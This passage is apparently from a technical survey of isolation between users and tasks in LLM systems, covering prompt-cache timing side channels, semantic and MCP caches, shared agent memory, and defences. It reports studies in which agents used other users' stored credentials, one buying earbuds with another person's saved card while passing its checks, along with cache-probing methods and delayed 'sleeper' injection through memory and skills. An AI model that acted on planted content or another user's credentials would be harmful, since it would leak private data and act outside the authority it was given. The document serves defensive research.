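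Users lose some speed if the classifier wrongly marks harmless text as sensitive, but if it wrongly clears Ana's account number, Ben can probe for it. SafeKV monitors for suspicious reuse, such as a sudden burst of probes, and makes the affected block private again. This should limit an attacker who needs a hundred requests per token, but it looks much weaker against someone checking a single known account number, who may have the answer before any burst occurs.

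CachePrune excludes individual sensitive tokens from sharing. A detector or user-supplied rules mark these tokens, and the engine shares cached results for stretches of the remaining text, even when they occur at different positions in two prompts. Wu and colleagues analysed a search data set in which users had written 8.8% of the average prompt. A standard personal-information detector marked 2.3% of that user text, or 0.2% of the whole prompt. CachePrune reduced the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a system without sharing, and reused cached results for up to 94.57% of tokens.

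The share of sensitive tokens is so low partly because of what the detector looks for. Ana's employer may consider "Are we closing the Lisbon office in March?" highly sensitive, but a detector for personal information could well clear every word because the question contains no name or account number. Both systems accept custom rules, but someone has to know in advance what to put in them.

If CachePrune fails to mark a sensitive token, an attacker can probe for it directly. Marking too much text breaks the prompt into smaller pieces and reduces reuse, but it also leaves less surrounding text from which to guess the hidden part. When Wu and colleagues tested such guessing separately, an attacker who had the non-sensitive tokens recovered 2.2% of the sensitive material exactly and 6.4% in meaning. Wu and colleagues consider this kind of inference outside the system's guarantee.

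Position-independent sharing can also affect integrity. A token's stored numbers reflect the text before it, so results computed in Ana's prompt may not quite fit Ben's. CachePrune looks for stretches of text that depend little on their surroundings, and Wu and colleagues found negligible differences in output quality. Similar quality does not guarantee non-interference, because a trace of Ana's context could still affect Ben's answer. Ordinary prefix reuse avoids this in principle, but Gu and colleagues found that one OpenAI model returned very slightly different numbers when it used its cache, perhaps because the cache stored values at lower precision.

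### Whether noise is a defence

A busy server responds at irregular speeds, which makes a fast reply harder to interpret. In September 2026 Abu Bakar reported seven experiments on how much of the timing signal remains. Most used a live vLLM server with real users. The test program sent pairs of requests, one uncached and one cached, while artificial clients added traffic.

The main measure was Cohen's d, the gap between the two average times divided by their typical spread. It fell from 0.78 without artificial clients to 0.21 with two. Increasing the number to four or eight produced no further statistically detectable drop. The drop also appeared on a vLLM system spread over two machines. Results for SGLang were inconclusive, partly because that engine shared its hardware with other work even in the "quiet" condition.

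Another experiment measured how often a randomly chosen uncached reply was slower than a randomly chosen cached one, where chance would give 50%. The uncached reply was slower 65% of the time without added traffic and 53% of the time when artificial requests overlapped about 61% of the test time. Under constant load, the figure was 57%. Abu Bakar suspects that bursts of traffic disturb the comparison more than a steady stream does, but the experiments did not monitor the scheduler directly.

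Abu Bakar rejects the idea that load is a defence, because an operator doesn't control it and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour or combine several probes. Under the quiet condition, a single pair gave the right answer 69.5% of the time, and by calculation a majority vote over nine pairs would be right 89.5% of the time. At the noisiest load, nine pairs would raise accuracy only from 52.5% to 56.2%. The nine-pair figures may overstate accuracy for an attacker who is after one particular prompt of Ana's, since the first probe caches the text. However, the vote ignores the size of each delay, which a better method could use.

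Chu and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only a reliable statistical difference in response times, so an operator using deliberate delays would have to slow cached replies until they resembled some of the slowest uncached ones. Users would lose most of the speed the cache was meant to provide. Gu and colleagues add that the provider would still save computation.

Some services also report cache use directly. DeepSeek's responses gave the number of tokens served from the cache, and Gu and colleagues used that number to confirm cache hits that they could not detect from response times. Anthropic's responses include a similar count. Anyone who shares a cache with Ana and can read this count learns R(p) without measuring response times. A harness can withhold the count from its users, but a colleague with direct access to the company's API account would still see it.

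### What providers document

Gu and colleagues audited 17 API providers in September and early October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that another account had just sent with those for new random prompts. They detected caching at eight providers and cache sharing between unrelated customers at seven. After they disclosed the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending global sharing or correcting their documentation.

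| Service | Documented boundary of the cache | Result of the 2024 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | Organisation, in an older edition of the documentation | Shared within an organisation, not beyond it |
| Claude through Google Cloud | Google Cloud project | Not tested |
| OpenAI | Organisation, as of 2024 | Chat model shared within an organisation; one embedding model shared globally, since repaired |
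| DeepSeek | User, as of 2024 | Separate for each user, confirmed from token counts |

The Anthropic entry comes from Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, and the boundary may have narrowed since. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party guide, lists workspace-level isolation for Anthropic's own API (a workspace is a subdivision of an organisation's account) and organisation-level isolation for Google's service. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, the better authority on Google's service, instead describes caches as unique to one project.

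Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that cache entries last five minutes, renewed with each use, or one hour at a higher price. The company keeps the KV data and hashes in memory until the entry expires, then promptly deletes them. This limits how long a probe can find Ana's text, but a frequently used prefix can stay in the cache all day.

Sharing is also cheaper at published prices. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to write to the five-minute cache and $0.20 to read from it. If each of the hundred users' requests arrives within five minutes of the previous one, one write and 99 reads of the 2,000-token system prompt cost about five cents, compared with a dollar for a hundred separate writes.

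An organisation boundary protects Ana's company from strangers but not Ana from her colleague Ben. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company concerned about this could create separate organisations for different groups of employees. The boundary may help even less if a software firm sells the expense agent to fifty companies and runs it through one API account, because the provider treats all fifty as the same organisation. The firm then has to separate them itself, with different workspaces or projects where those divide the cache, or with a tenant-specific string early in the prompt.

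### Caches that return whole answers

A prefix cache reuses part of an earlier computation, but the model still answers the new prompt. A response cache stores finished answers and returns them without running the model. Some response caches require the new prompt to be identical to the old one. A semantic cache also accepts similar questions. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the stored answer to the nearest earlier question if the two are close enough.

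Ana asks, "How much have I spent on travel this year?" and Ben types the same question an hour later. If a response cache matches questions only by their wording, it gives Ben Ana's total. Ben gets a wrong answer and Ana's private information leaks, even though nobody attacked the system or measured response times.

The cache therefore has to look up more than the question:

key = (tenant, user, permissions, question)

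The cache key should include the user because "I" refers to a different person depending on who asks. It should also include permissions because a person's access can change. If Ana could read the payroll folder in May but lost access in June, an answer stored in May should no longer match her request. For questions that don't refer to anyone, such as one about the hotel limit in Lisbon, a company could leave out the user and let everyone with the same permissions share an answer, as long as it made sure the answer used only material they may all read.

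In a semantic cache, the first three parts must match exactly, and only the question may match approximately. Adding a salt to the question doesn't achieve this because, as Addagada explains, a salt makes two hashes different but doesn't make two meanings less similar, so the system has to divide the search index itself. KVGov excludes semantic caches from its protection for this reason, and its evaluation did not test a divided index. The harness should select the asking user's part of the index before searching. If it searches the whole index and checks ownership afterwards, Ben's question may match Ana's answer most closely, and the search may miss a usable answer of his own.

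A shared semantic cache is also easier to probe, because an attacker doesn't need to know the exact words. InputSnatch attacked this kind of cache as well, and Addagada reports extraction rates of 43% to 100% across thirteen areas of law.

### Cache scope and lifetime in MCP

Caches also sit between an agent and its tools. The July 2026 revision of MCP, which removed sessions, lets clients cache certain results. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to attach two fields to six kinds of result, including lists of tools and the contents of a resource such as a file. The six do not include the results of ordinary tool calls.

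The first field, cacheScope, is either "public" or "private". Any client or shared gateway may give a public result to any user. A cache may reuse a private result only within the same authorisation context, and a different access token requires a different cache. The second field, ttlMs, is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the result as fresh.

The cache key in the specification consists of the request method and the parameters that affect the result, such as a file's address. It doesn't include the user, so keeping different users' cached results separate depends on cacheScope. If a server mistakenly marks Ana's invoice file as public, a gateway may give Ben the cached copy, even though Ana had to log in to fetch it. The specification forbids servers to rely on cacheScope for access control, but the server's access check can't catch this error because Ben's request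 never reaches the server.

A correct "private" label may not be enough either. If a company's gateway uses one access token for all its employees, a cache that separates results by token stores Ana's and Ben's results together. As with shared OAuth clients, the gateway has to add the verified user to the cache key.

In the official Python toolkit, every result is private and has a lifetime of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. A developer who forgets the settings therefore loses some speed but exposes nothing. However, clients may ignore these fields, and a badly written client could still cache results it should not.

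The lifetime also affects how quickly a loss of access takes effect. Suppose Ana's client fetches a file at 9:30 with a lifetime of one hour, and the company withdraws her access at 10:00. The client may keep using its copy until 10:30, or longer if the server is unreachable, since the specification allows stale copies during an outage. A change notification from the server can end the lifetime early. A new access token would also require a new cache, but withdrawing permission at the server doesn't necessarily replace the token Ana already has.

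## Long-term memory, separate or shared

Cached entries usually expire within minutes or hours, which limits the harm from a mistake about who may read them. Long-term memory doesn't expire unless someone sets a limit. A note that the expense agent saves about Ana in October may be retrieved in March, in an unrelated session. The model also writes the note in its own words, so if the harness doesn't record the owner, it may be impossible to tell from the text whose note it is.

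### From a message to a stored record

*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory service designed at Microsoft for many users and many agents. Suppose Ana writes, "I've moved to the Lisbon office. What's the hotel limit there?" A language model first decides whether the message calls for creating, reading, updating or deleting a memory, and in this case it calls for creating and reading. The model then extracts the new fact along with a few keywords, and labels the fact private or public. Before saving it, the service compares it with existing records to replace an outdated one or avoid saving a duplicate.

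AIM searches by meaning, much as a semantic cache does. It stores the fact and its keywords as a vector of 3,072 numbers, converts each question q in the same way and compares it with each candidate memory m:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as they tend to for texts with similar meanings. AIM discards weak matches, uses a language model to score the rest for relevance, and averages each relevance score with a recency score. The harness puts the few memories with the highest averages into the context.

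The formula has no term that identifies a person. A note about Ana's travel spending may be the best match for Ben's question about his own, so something outside the formula has to restrict the results to Ben's records.

### One store each, or one store with a filter

The harness can keep a distinct store for each user and open Ben's store once it has verified that Ben is asking. Ana's records are then absent from the index that the search runs on. The alternative is a single pooled store in which every record carries its owner, with a condition on each query. In AIM the condition is

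visible(u, m) = m is public, or u owns m

and the index applies it during the search, so another user's private records never become candidates. Only the user who created a record may change or delete it, even if it is public.

Mem0's pooled store uses four identifiers in its filter:

| Identifier | What it distinguishes | Value for Ana's invoice summary |
|---|---|---|
| User | One person from another | Ana |
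| Agent | One agent from another | The expense agent |
| Run | One session or job from another | Tuesday's summary |
| App | One application from another | The finance department's tool |

A search on Ana's user identifier can return everything the agents have stored about her, and adding the run identifier narrows it to the current job. Isolation depends mainly on the user identifier, because in a plain filter of this kind, a query that names the agent but omits the user matches the records of everyone the agent serves.

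In the pooled design, every route to the data must apply the right condition, and developers have missed several. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a system called AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users. According to a later issue report, AgentMemory's shared search path did not filter by agent.

Records can leak through direct lookups as well as searches. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service that divides a tenant's agents into groups. An agent whose trust level was too low to read across groups could still fetch another group's record by supplying the record's identifier. The service correctly identified the calling agent, but the code that returned single records checked only whether the tenant matched, not the agent's group or trust level.

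Maintenance jobs can cross the boundary too. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes one that looked for near-duplicates across all users' memories and suppressed the less important record of each pair. A tenant who wrote many records marked as important could make another tenant's similar records disappear from recall without reading any of them. A user could also infer that somebody else had stored something similar by watching which records the job suppressed. Restricting the job to one owner's records at a time fixed both problems. AIM likewise compares a private memory only with the same user's private memories.

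Separate stores need fewer such conditions because the harness decides once which store to open. That decision can still be wrong, and opening Ana's store for Ben is as complete a failure as attaching her session to his request. A maintenance job with access to every store can still mix their contents.

MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, provides the evidence on whether these designs stop leaks. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, the study used synthetic users and traced leaks between them to pooled retrieval that returned other users' entries. Dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking who owned the returned text before the model saw it could each block this path.

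Checking ownership after the search is less convenient than the other two controls because it discards whatever belongs to someone else. If the five closest records are all Ana's, Ben gets nothing, even if the sixth was his. The check works better as a backstop behind one of the other controls, because it catches another user's record no matter which faulty query returned it. OpenAI's later check on data from its cache served the same purpose.

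### Leaks through Ben's own tools

Even when memory is perfectly separated between users, Ben's own memories are still in his context, and the agent may pass them on. If he asks it to book a medical appointment, it may include health details from memory in its call to the clinic's booking service. Every ownership check passes because Ben owns the memories and made the request.

*Isolated but Exposed*, from July 2026, examined what a dishonest tool provider could collect in this way. In a controlled simulation with agents based on GPT-5-mini, a malicious tool extracted 80.0% of a user's memory records when the agent could call it without limit, and 47.0% when users triggered it only 20 times. In a deployment with many users, the provider could use the tool's OAuth login to link the records to named people. Part of the method depended on planted content that persisted into the user's later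 tasks.

These figures come from a simulation and a tool built to attack, so they don't measure how much ordinary tools receive. They do show that isolating users from one another doesn't fully protect memory. Retrieving a record and sending it to a particular outside service need separate checks. Lin and colleagues' EP-Mem design attaches the user's disclosure rules to memories and applies them during storage, retrieval and generation, with exceptions for particular audiences. Under such a rule, a hotel's booking tool could receive Ben's name and dates but none of his medical history.

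### "Last year" in a shared memory

A team may want its agent to remember things across users, so that if Ana spends half an hour teaching it to match invoices to purchase orders, Ben doesn't have to teach it again. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that frameworks for several cooperating agents are usually at one of two extremes. They either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which prevents the agents from learning from one another.

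Sharing can also produce wrong answers from records that everyone was entitled to read. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three users of a hospital database. User A asks the agent to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the calendar year and correctly answers zero. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers two. The agent saves this exchange. When User C asks the question without B's explanation, the agent applies B's definition and wrongly answers two. Nothing in the answer shows User C that it relied on another user's definition.

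Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination and divide it into three types, according to what the agent carries over:

| Type | What carries over | In the medical databases | In a simulated Slack workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of a term | "Lab tests" now includes microbiology cultures | The agent treats the #general channel as reserved for announcements, so a survey meant for the largest channel goes elsewhere |
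| Transformation | A way of processing results | Costs come back rounded to whole numbers | A plain summary acquires an "action item" line |
| Procedural | A way of working | The agent counts each patient once when the question asks for every occurrence | It skips messages containing links when ranking users by message count |

To show that a stored record caused the error, they compared two runs of the later user's task. Let S be the shared memory before the earlier user's exchange and S⁺ the memory after it. R retrieves the material relevant to the later task x, and f is the agent:

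y⁻ = f(x, R(S))

y⁺ = f(x, R(S⁺))

An added record counted as contamination if it made the outcome worse. Unlike strict non-interference, this test allows helpful influence, which a shared memory must permit.

The medical tests used EHRAgent, which writes code to query patient records and saves earlier questions and their solutions as examples. Yang and colleagues ran it on two hospital data sets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The Slack tests used MURMUR, an agent framework that keeps all users' conversations in one shared context. Across the three data sets, the researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who introduced them. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks and ran each pair three times.

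They also tested a sanitiser. Before the system saved an exchange, a language model rewrote it to keep the useful content and remove personal definitions, formatting choices and habits. If it could not separate them, the system saved nothing. Each cell below gives the contamination rate without the sanitiser and then with it:

| Data set | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
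| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 59.6% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 70.7% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57.4% → 6% |

The sanitiser worked well on Slack because the shared memory there was conversation, so removing the sentence that stated a convention left little for the agent to follow. EHRAgent's records also contained program code. The sanitiser could delete the words "round to the nearest integer" but leave the rounding in the saved code, which the agent then used as a template. A second filter could in principle find a single rounding function, but a procedural habit is harder to remove because it affects how the whole program joins and counts its data.

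MIMIC-III has a more complicated database than eICU, with 17 tables, and more than half its queries join at least three. Yang and colleagues think this made the agent copy old code more often, which would explain why rounding rules and the like survived on MIMIC-III but mostly disappeared on eICU. One advantage of the complexity was that 41% of the MIMIC-III failures without the sanitiser produced no answer, so the user could see that something had gone wrong. On eICU, 98% were wrong answers that looked normal.

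These rates are for tasks that a stored convention could spoil. The researchers wrote each convention so that misusing it would cause a verifiable error, then chose related tasks that the agent had solved without it. A random question from a colleague would be at much lower risk. Choosing tasks the agent had already solved may also have raised the rates slightly, since a model that sometimes fails by chance will fail some of them when rerun. Every test used GPT-4o, which was almost two years old when the study appeared in April 2026.

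No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, so the size of the effect in them is unknown. The cause doesn't look specific to GPT-4o, though, because an agent that receives B's definition without a note that it applied only to B has little basis for rejecting it, however capable the model is. Yang and colleagues suggest recording who and what a saved item was for, checking it again before reusing it for another user's task, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of copying the old program.

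### When the agent finds someone else's password

The closest evidence from newer models concerns a more dangerous kind of record, login credentials. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., October 2026) tested whether an agent working for one user would use another user's password if shared memory supplied it. The study used AppWorld, a simulated environment of apps and people, and put 763 past logins from 99 users into the shared memory. The experiment included no attackers.

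So and colleagues measured three events separately: another person's login reaching the prompt, the agent acting with it, and the other person's account changing. If no agent can use a login it has not seen, and only the account's own login can change the account, the rates multiply:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse | exposure) × P(change | misuse)

In the main configuration, the retrieved notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 configurations, and only dividing the memory store by user removed this exposure.

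Misuse was rare under these ordinary conditions. DeepSeek's agent used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with somebody else's, worded as though it came from the user's earlier sessions. Each of the seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of those runs. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5.

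Naming the owner of the credentials sharply reduced misuse. One wording said that the agent had logged in with a certain username and password in an "earlier session", and another was identical except that it also said whom the session had been for. Across all seven models, adding the name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one. Misuse also fell when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents were not simply comparing the owner's name with the username.

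The position of the owner's name, or at least its form, also affected misuse. A tag with the owner's name at the end of the line eliminated misuse by Grok 4.7 but barely affected Sonnet, which still misused the login in 28 of 35 runs. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials cut DeepSeek's misuse from 31 runs to 13, but Sonnet's only from 31 to 25. Naming the owner in a sentence was safer, but when memory held only the user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with such notes. Putting an owner field first kept the agents about as willing to use stored logins as before.

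The owner's name helps only if it is correct. When So and colleagues wrote the requester's name beside somebody else's login, in a field at the start of the line, DeepSeek used that login in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 30. The harness therefore has to take the owner from the verified login, as with session keys. The researchers treat the label as a second layer behind separate stores or access control. Their stress test deliberately used an unfavourable case in one simulated environment, so its misuse rates are not estimates for deployed systems.

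The study also found that ordinary success tests miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed the official check while using another person's login. In one of these runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests. The benchmark in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) adds separate tests for what memory retains and leaks, since the programs that check task success don't measure retention or leakage.

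A company can avoid much of this danger by keeping passwords and tokens out of searchable memory. If a credential store releases a login only for the verified user, an agent working for someone else doesn't receive Alice's login and can't mistake it for theirs. The agent could still act with borrowed authority, which is an escalation as well as a memory fault.

### How much sharing helps

Sharing memory between users has a modest measured benefit. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ShareMem, which shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences in that user's memory. A procedure learned from Ana might include the steps for filling in an expense form and an instruction to check the user's preferred currency. When the agent works for Ben, it looks up his currency in his memory. The environment determines whose preferences the agent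 may search.

Hu and colleagues compared this with a memory that held only the user's own experience and preferences, using four models and three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Gain from ShareMem, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Correct steps on real websites | 2.35 to 4.10 |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Average success on personalised service tasks | 1.25 to 2.46 |
| MemoryCode | Compliance with coding rules given in earlier sessions | 0.16 to 2.91 |

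The Mind2Web comparison is somewhat biased towards sharing because it excluded the user's own earlier experience with the same website. Hu and colleagues found that sharing helped most when the user had little relevant experience. A new employee should therefore gain more from sharing than someone who has used the agent for a year.

They also tried a version that added other users' preferences, marked with their source and described to the agent as hints without authority. Its average success on VitaBench was below ShareMem's for all four models. On MemoryCode it scored 50.05 with Google's Gemma model, compared with 57.63 for ShareMem and 56.91 for a memory with only the user's own preferences. So other users' preferences can reduce performance even when labelled, which fits what Yang and colleagues found with unlabelled ones.

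A contamination rate of 60% can't be meaningfully subtracted from a gain of three points, because Yang and colleagues selected tasks that a stored convention could spoil, while Hu and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks, where most tasks may not be at risk. An average can also rise while some users get worse results. If sharing corrects five of Ben's answers and spoils two of Ana's, the team's score still improves.

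Both studies support sharing general methods and keeping one person's definitions and preferences local, so they agree more than their headline figures suggest. They leave some doubt about how to separate the two. ShareMem shares procedures, but Yang and colleagues' sanitiser was least successful at removing procedural habits from saved code. ShareMem instructs a language model to replace personal values with general slots, which should work better on written advice than on finished programs. The expense agent could probably share the advice "check which currency the user reports in" safely, but not a saved script that converts everything to dollars.

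### Deciding what enters shared memory

A shared store also needs rules about who may read and who may publish. AIM uses a language model to decide whether each memory is private or public. On Johnson and colleagues' own benchmark of 672 synthetic interactions by 93 users, the model chose correctly 96.0% of the time. The index enforces the label exactly, even when it is wrong. If the model marks Ana's salary as public, the service will make it available to every user, and no later ownership check will block access.

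*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) relies more on people. Users save a workspace containing task specifications, tool settings and generated code, and colleagues load it into their own sessions. The workspace leaves out conversations, reasoning and logs of tool calls. Owners control it, stewards may edit it, and viewers may query it or use it with their own data. This design reduces accidental sharing of conversations, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that generated code can still carry its author's assumptions.

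Neither scheme handles permissions as fine-grained as those of an ordinary company, where Ana can read the payroll folder, Ben can read the travel folder, and their access changes if they change jobs. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for this situation, with a private memory tier for each user and a shared tier. Each memory carries an unalterable record of who contributed it, when, which agents produced it, and which resources they used. A language model can redact or paraphrase a memory before the system shares it.

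The system describes permissions with two sets of links that change over time. One connects users to the agents they may call, and the other connects agents to the resources they may use. When agent a works for user u at time t, a memory m is eligible only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Here A(m) is the set of agents that produced the memory, and R(m) is the set of resources they used. A(u, t) contains the agents that u may now call, and R(a, t) contains the resources that a may now use. The separate private tier adds the user's own restriction. Because the test uses current permissions, an administrator can change what the next search can return by removing a link, without editing the memory.

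Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the fully shared case with five simulated users asking questions about news articles. Accuracy was about the same with shared and isolated memories, but sharing reduced the number of calls to outside resources. In other tests, users had unequal permissions, or permissions changed during the run.

Their rule has a gap if applied unchanged to the expense agent. It asks which resources the agent may use and which agents the user may call, but not which resources the user may read. Suppose Ana and Ben both call the same agent, and that agent can read the payroll folder. A shared memory drawn from payroll passes both tests for Ben, even if he could never open the folder himself. A company can close the gap by giving different groups of users different agents, or by adding the user's own permissions to the rule:

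R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) ∩ R(u, t)

where R(u, t) contains the resources that the user may read at the moment of asking. The memory becomes eligible only if the agent and the user may both still use every source behind it.

### Ben leaves the project

In March, for example, Ben is working on a confidential office-move project, and the agent summarises three of its budget files for him and saves the summary. In May the company takes him off the project and withdraws his access to the files. In June he asks the agent how much the company has set aside for the move.

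A plain ownership filter wrongly returns the summary, which carries Ben's user identifier because the agent wrote it while working for him. Ben then learns from the agent's memory what he can no longer read in the files. The rule with R(u, t) withholds the summary because Ben has lost access to its sources. The agent should then answer as though the summary didn't exist, as it should with another user's session.

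If Ben or the harness published the summary to the project's shared memory, Ana may retrieve it as long as she can read all three files, even though Ben has left. If it stayed in Ben's private store, nobody can retrieve it, because Ana has no access to that store and the provenance rule blocks Ben. The company can leave it there in case Ben returns, delete it, or have someone responsible for the project move it to the shared store after checking that it contains nothing private to Ben.

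Ben's loss of access alone does not require deleting the summary. Access control determines who may read a record now, and the rest of the team may still need this one. Lin and colleagues propose a test that distinguishes hiding a record from deleting it. The test compares three continuations of one history, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. A system that hid the summary when access was lost can return it when access is regained, perhaps after checking whether the files have changed, but a system that deleted the summary has to write it again.

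The answer changes if the files themselves must be deleted because of a valid erasure request or the company's retention rules. A summary can preserve the contents of a deleted file, so the system must also find and remove whatever it derived from that file. Restoring a backup must not undo these deletions. Lin and colleagues require a restored memory to obey current deletions and permissions, so a backup from April may restore the summary for Ana but not for Ben.

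The more conversation a memory summarises, the more information is lost when one of its sources has to be hidden or deleted. Lin and colleagues report results from LinEra, which records every source the model could see while writing a memory and makes the memory unreadable when one of those sources is deleted. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. A score for answering questions from the remaining memories fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries.

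The same reasoning applies to access. If the agent's March summary also says that Ben prefers aisle seats, he loses access to that note along with the budget, because the rule applies to the whole record. Saving the preference and the budget separately avoids this, but it doesn't remove every conflict. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents at 2,218 checkpoints in 91 long episodes with several participants and found a consistent tension between usefulness, access control and forgetting.

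The check must also cover copies outside the memory store. The summary may still be in a conversation that Ben left open in March, a cached answer, a file in a persistent sandbox or the plan for an unfinished task, and filtering the next memory search doesn't affect any of these. The harness has to rebuild the context of open sessions under Ben's current permissions and apply the same provenance rule to saved answers and files.

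Ben himself will still remember the figure. If he mentions it in June while asking about something else, the agent may save it as a fact Ben supplied, with no project file in its provenance. The rule will then let him retrieve it, and if the agent publishes the note to shared memory, everyone else will be able to retrieve it too.

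## Carry-over between tasks of the same user

Isolating users from each other does not prevent carry-over between two tasks of the same user. Suppose Ana asks an agent on Monday to summarise a supplier's invoices and leave out anything under €50. On Tuesday she asks for her total travel spending this year. If the agent still leaves out everything under €50, her total will be wrong, and ownership checks won't catch the error because all the records are hers.

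Some of what one task leaves behind may still be useful in a later task for the same user. Whether an item should carry over depends on whether it was valid beyond the task that produced it.

| What Tuesday's task inherits | Valid beyond Monday's task | Valid only for Monday's task |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "I report in euros" | "Leave out anything under €50" |
| Files | The finished summary | Unchecked figures; a script for one supplier's invoices |
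| Approvals | A standing permission to read her invoices | Permission to run one script |
| Credentials | Her login to the company's travel site | A payments:write token for one correction |

An agent that saves notes for itself can easily record a user's claim as more authoritative than it was. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 1,600 tasks in which a user made a claim in one chat and asked a related question in a fresh one. The claim could reach the second chat only if the agent chose to save it in a note. The later answer relied on the claim 68.1% of the time if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already accept, which would exaggerate the gap. But a strong instruction against saving lowered the rate to that of runs without a note. In 38.8% of runs, the agent wrote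 the claim down with more authority than the user had given it.

### Four agents without task isolation

In May 2026 Pirch and colleagues reported that none of the four agents they studied (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) deliberately isolated one task from another. The results of successive tool calls go into one context, where each can influence the next. Some separation may happen by accident when the harness summarises a long conversation. The researchers also tested skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of job, sometimes with their own programs. These tests did not apply to IronClaw. On the other three agents, a malicious skill could read another skill's private log and write directly into the agent's memory.

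Operating systems solved a similar problem by giving each process separate memory and letting processes exchange data only through explicit channels such as files. Pirch and colleagues propose the same for agents, with each tool call getting defined inputs and outputs and a context containing only the data it needs. The harness could clean a result before passing it on, label it with its source, or run each skill in a fresh context with few permissions. The tool that adds up Ana's travel receipts would then never receive Monday's instruction about €50. Pirch and colleagues argue that this is feasible but did not build it.

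### Approvals that outlast their task

Coding agents usually ask before running a risky command, and many store the answer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that approvals could survive into later tasks and sessions. Four agents turned an approval into a reusable rule, but the rules differed in breadth. Goose stored the tool's name, while OpenCode stored the exact command.

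The researchers then counted the later actions that would have needed approval in a fresh installation but no longer did. After one harmless task, the share was 100% for Goose and 12% for Gemini CLI. After 64 tasks, it was 84% for Gemini CLI, 12% for Codex and 11% for OpenCode.

In a simulation with 508 attack cases, approvals that covered whole tools and had accumulated over 64 tasks let up to 35.1% of attacks succeed, depending on the model. Without stored approvals, no attacks succeeded, although that baseline assumes the user would have refused every request. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never attempted the harmful action, and no attack on it succeeded under any policy. Limiting each approval to the exact resource it was given for reduced the highest success rate to 3.9%, and limiting it to the task reduced the rate to zero. With the task limit, however, the user has to approve the same harmless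 action again in every new task.

Exact matching doesn't detect changes to the file a command runs. If Ana approves a command on Monday and the script it runs changes overnight, the same command still matches her approval on Tuesday.

### Harm that waits for a later request

An attacker can exploit carry-over. For example, a hostile invoice may do no harm during the task in which the agent reads it, but cause harm later if the agent saves part of it and acts on that part. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a Sleeper Attack and compares attacks that store the content in the session's conversation, in long-term memory and in reusable skills.

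They wrote 474 cases and made four versions of each, one for each kind of state and one in which the attack had to work within a single request. That gave 1,896 tests, which they ran on seven models with simulated tools. In the delayed versions, the agent met the hostile content during the first request, and the second request was harmless in itself. Fixed rules decided whether the harmful action had taken place. The table gives average success rates:

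| What the attacker planted | Single request | Conversation | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs further details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False information worked best because the agent could do what the user wanted and still get a crucial detail wrong. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, and it deleted the product whose number the attacker had supplied. Checking whether the tool suited the request would not have prevented the deletion.

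The averages don't show the large differences between models. GPT-5.4 never carried out instructions planted in the conversation, but it carried out those planted in memory or skills in about 35% of cases. Each kind of state also had its own attack template, which may account for some of the difference between them.

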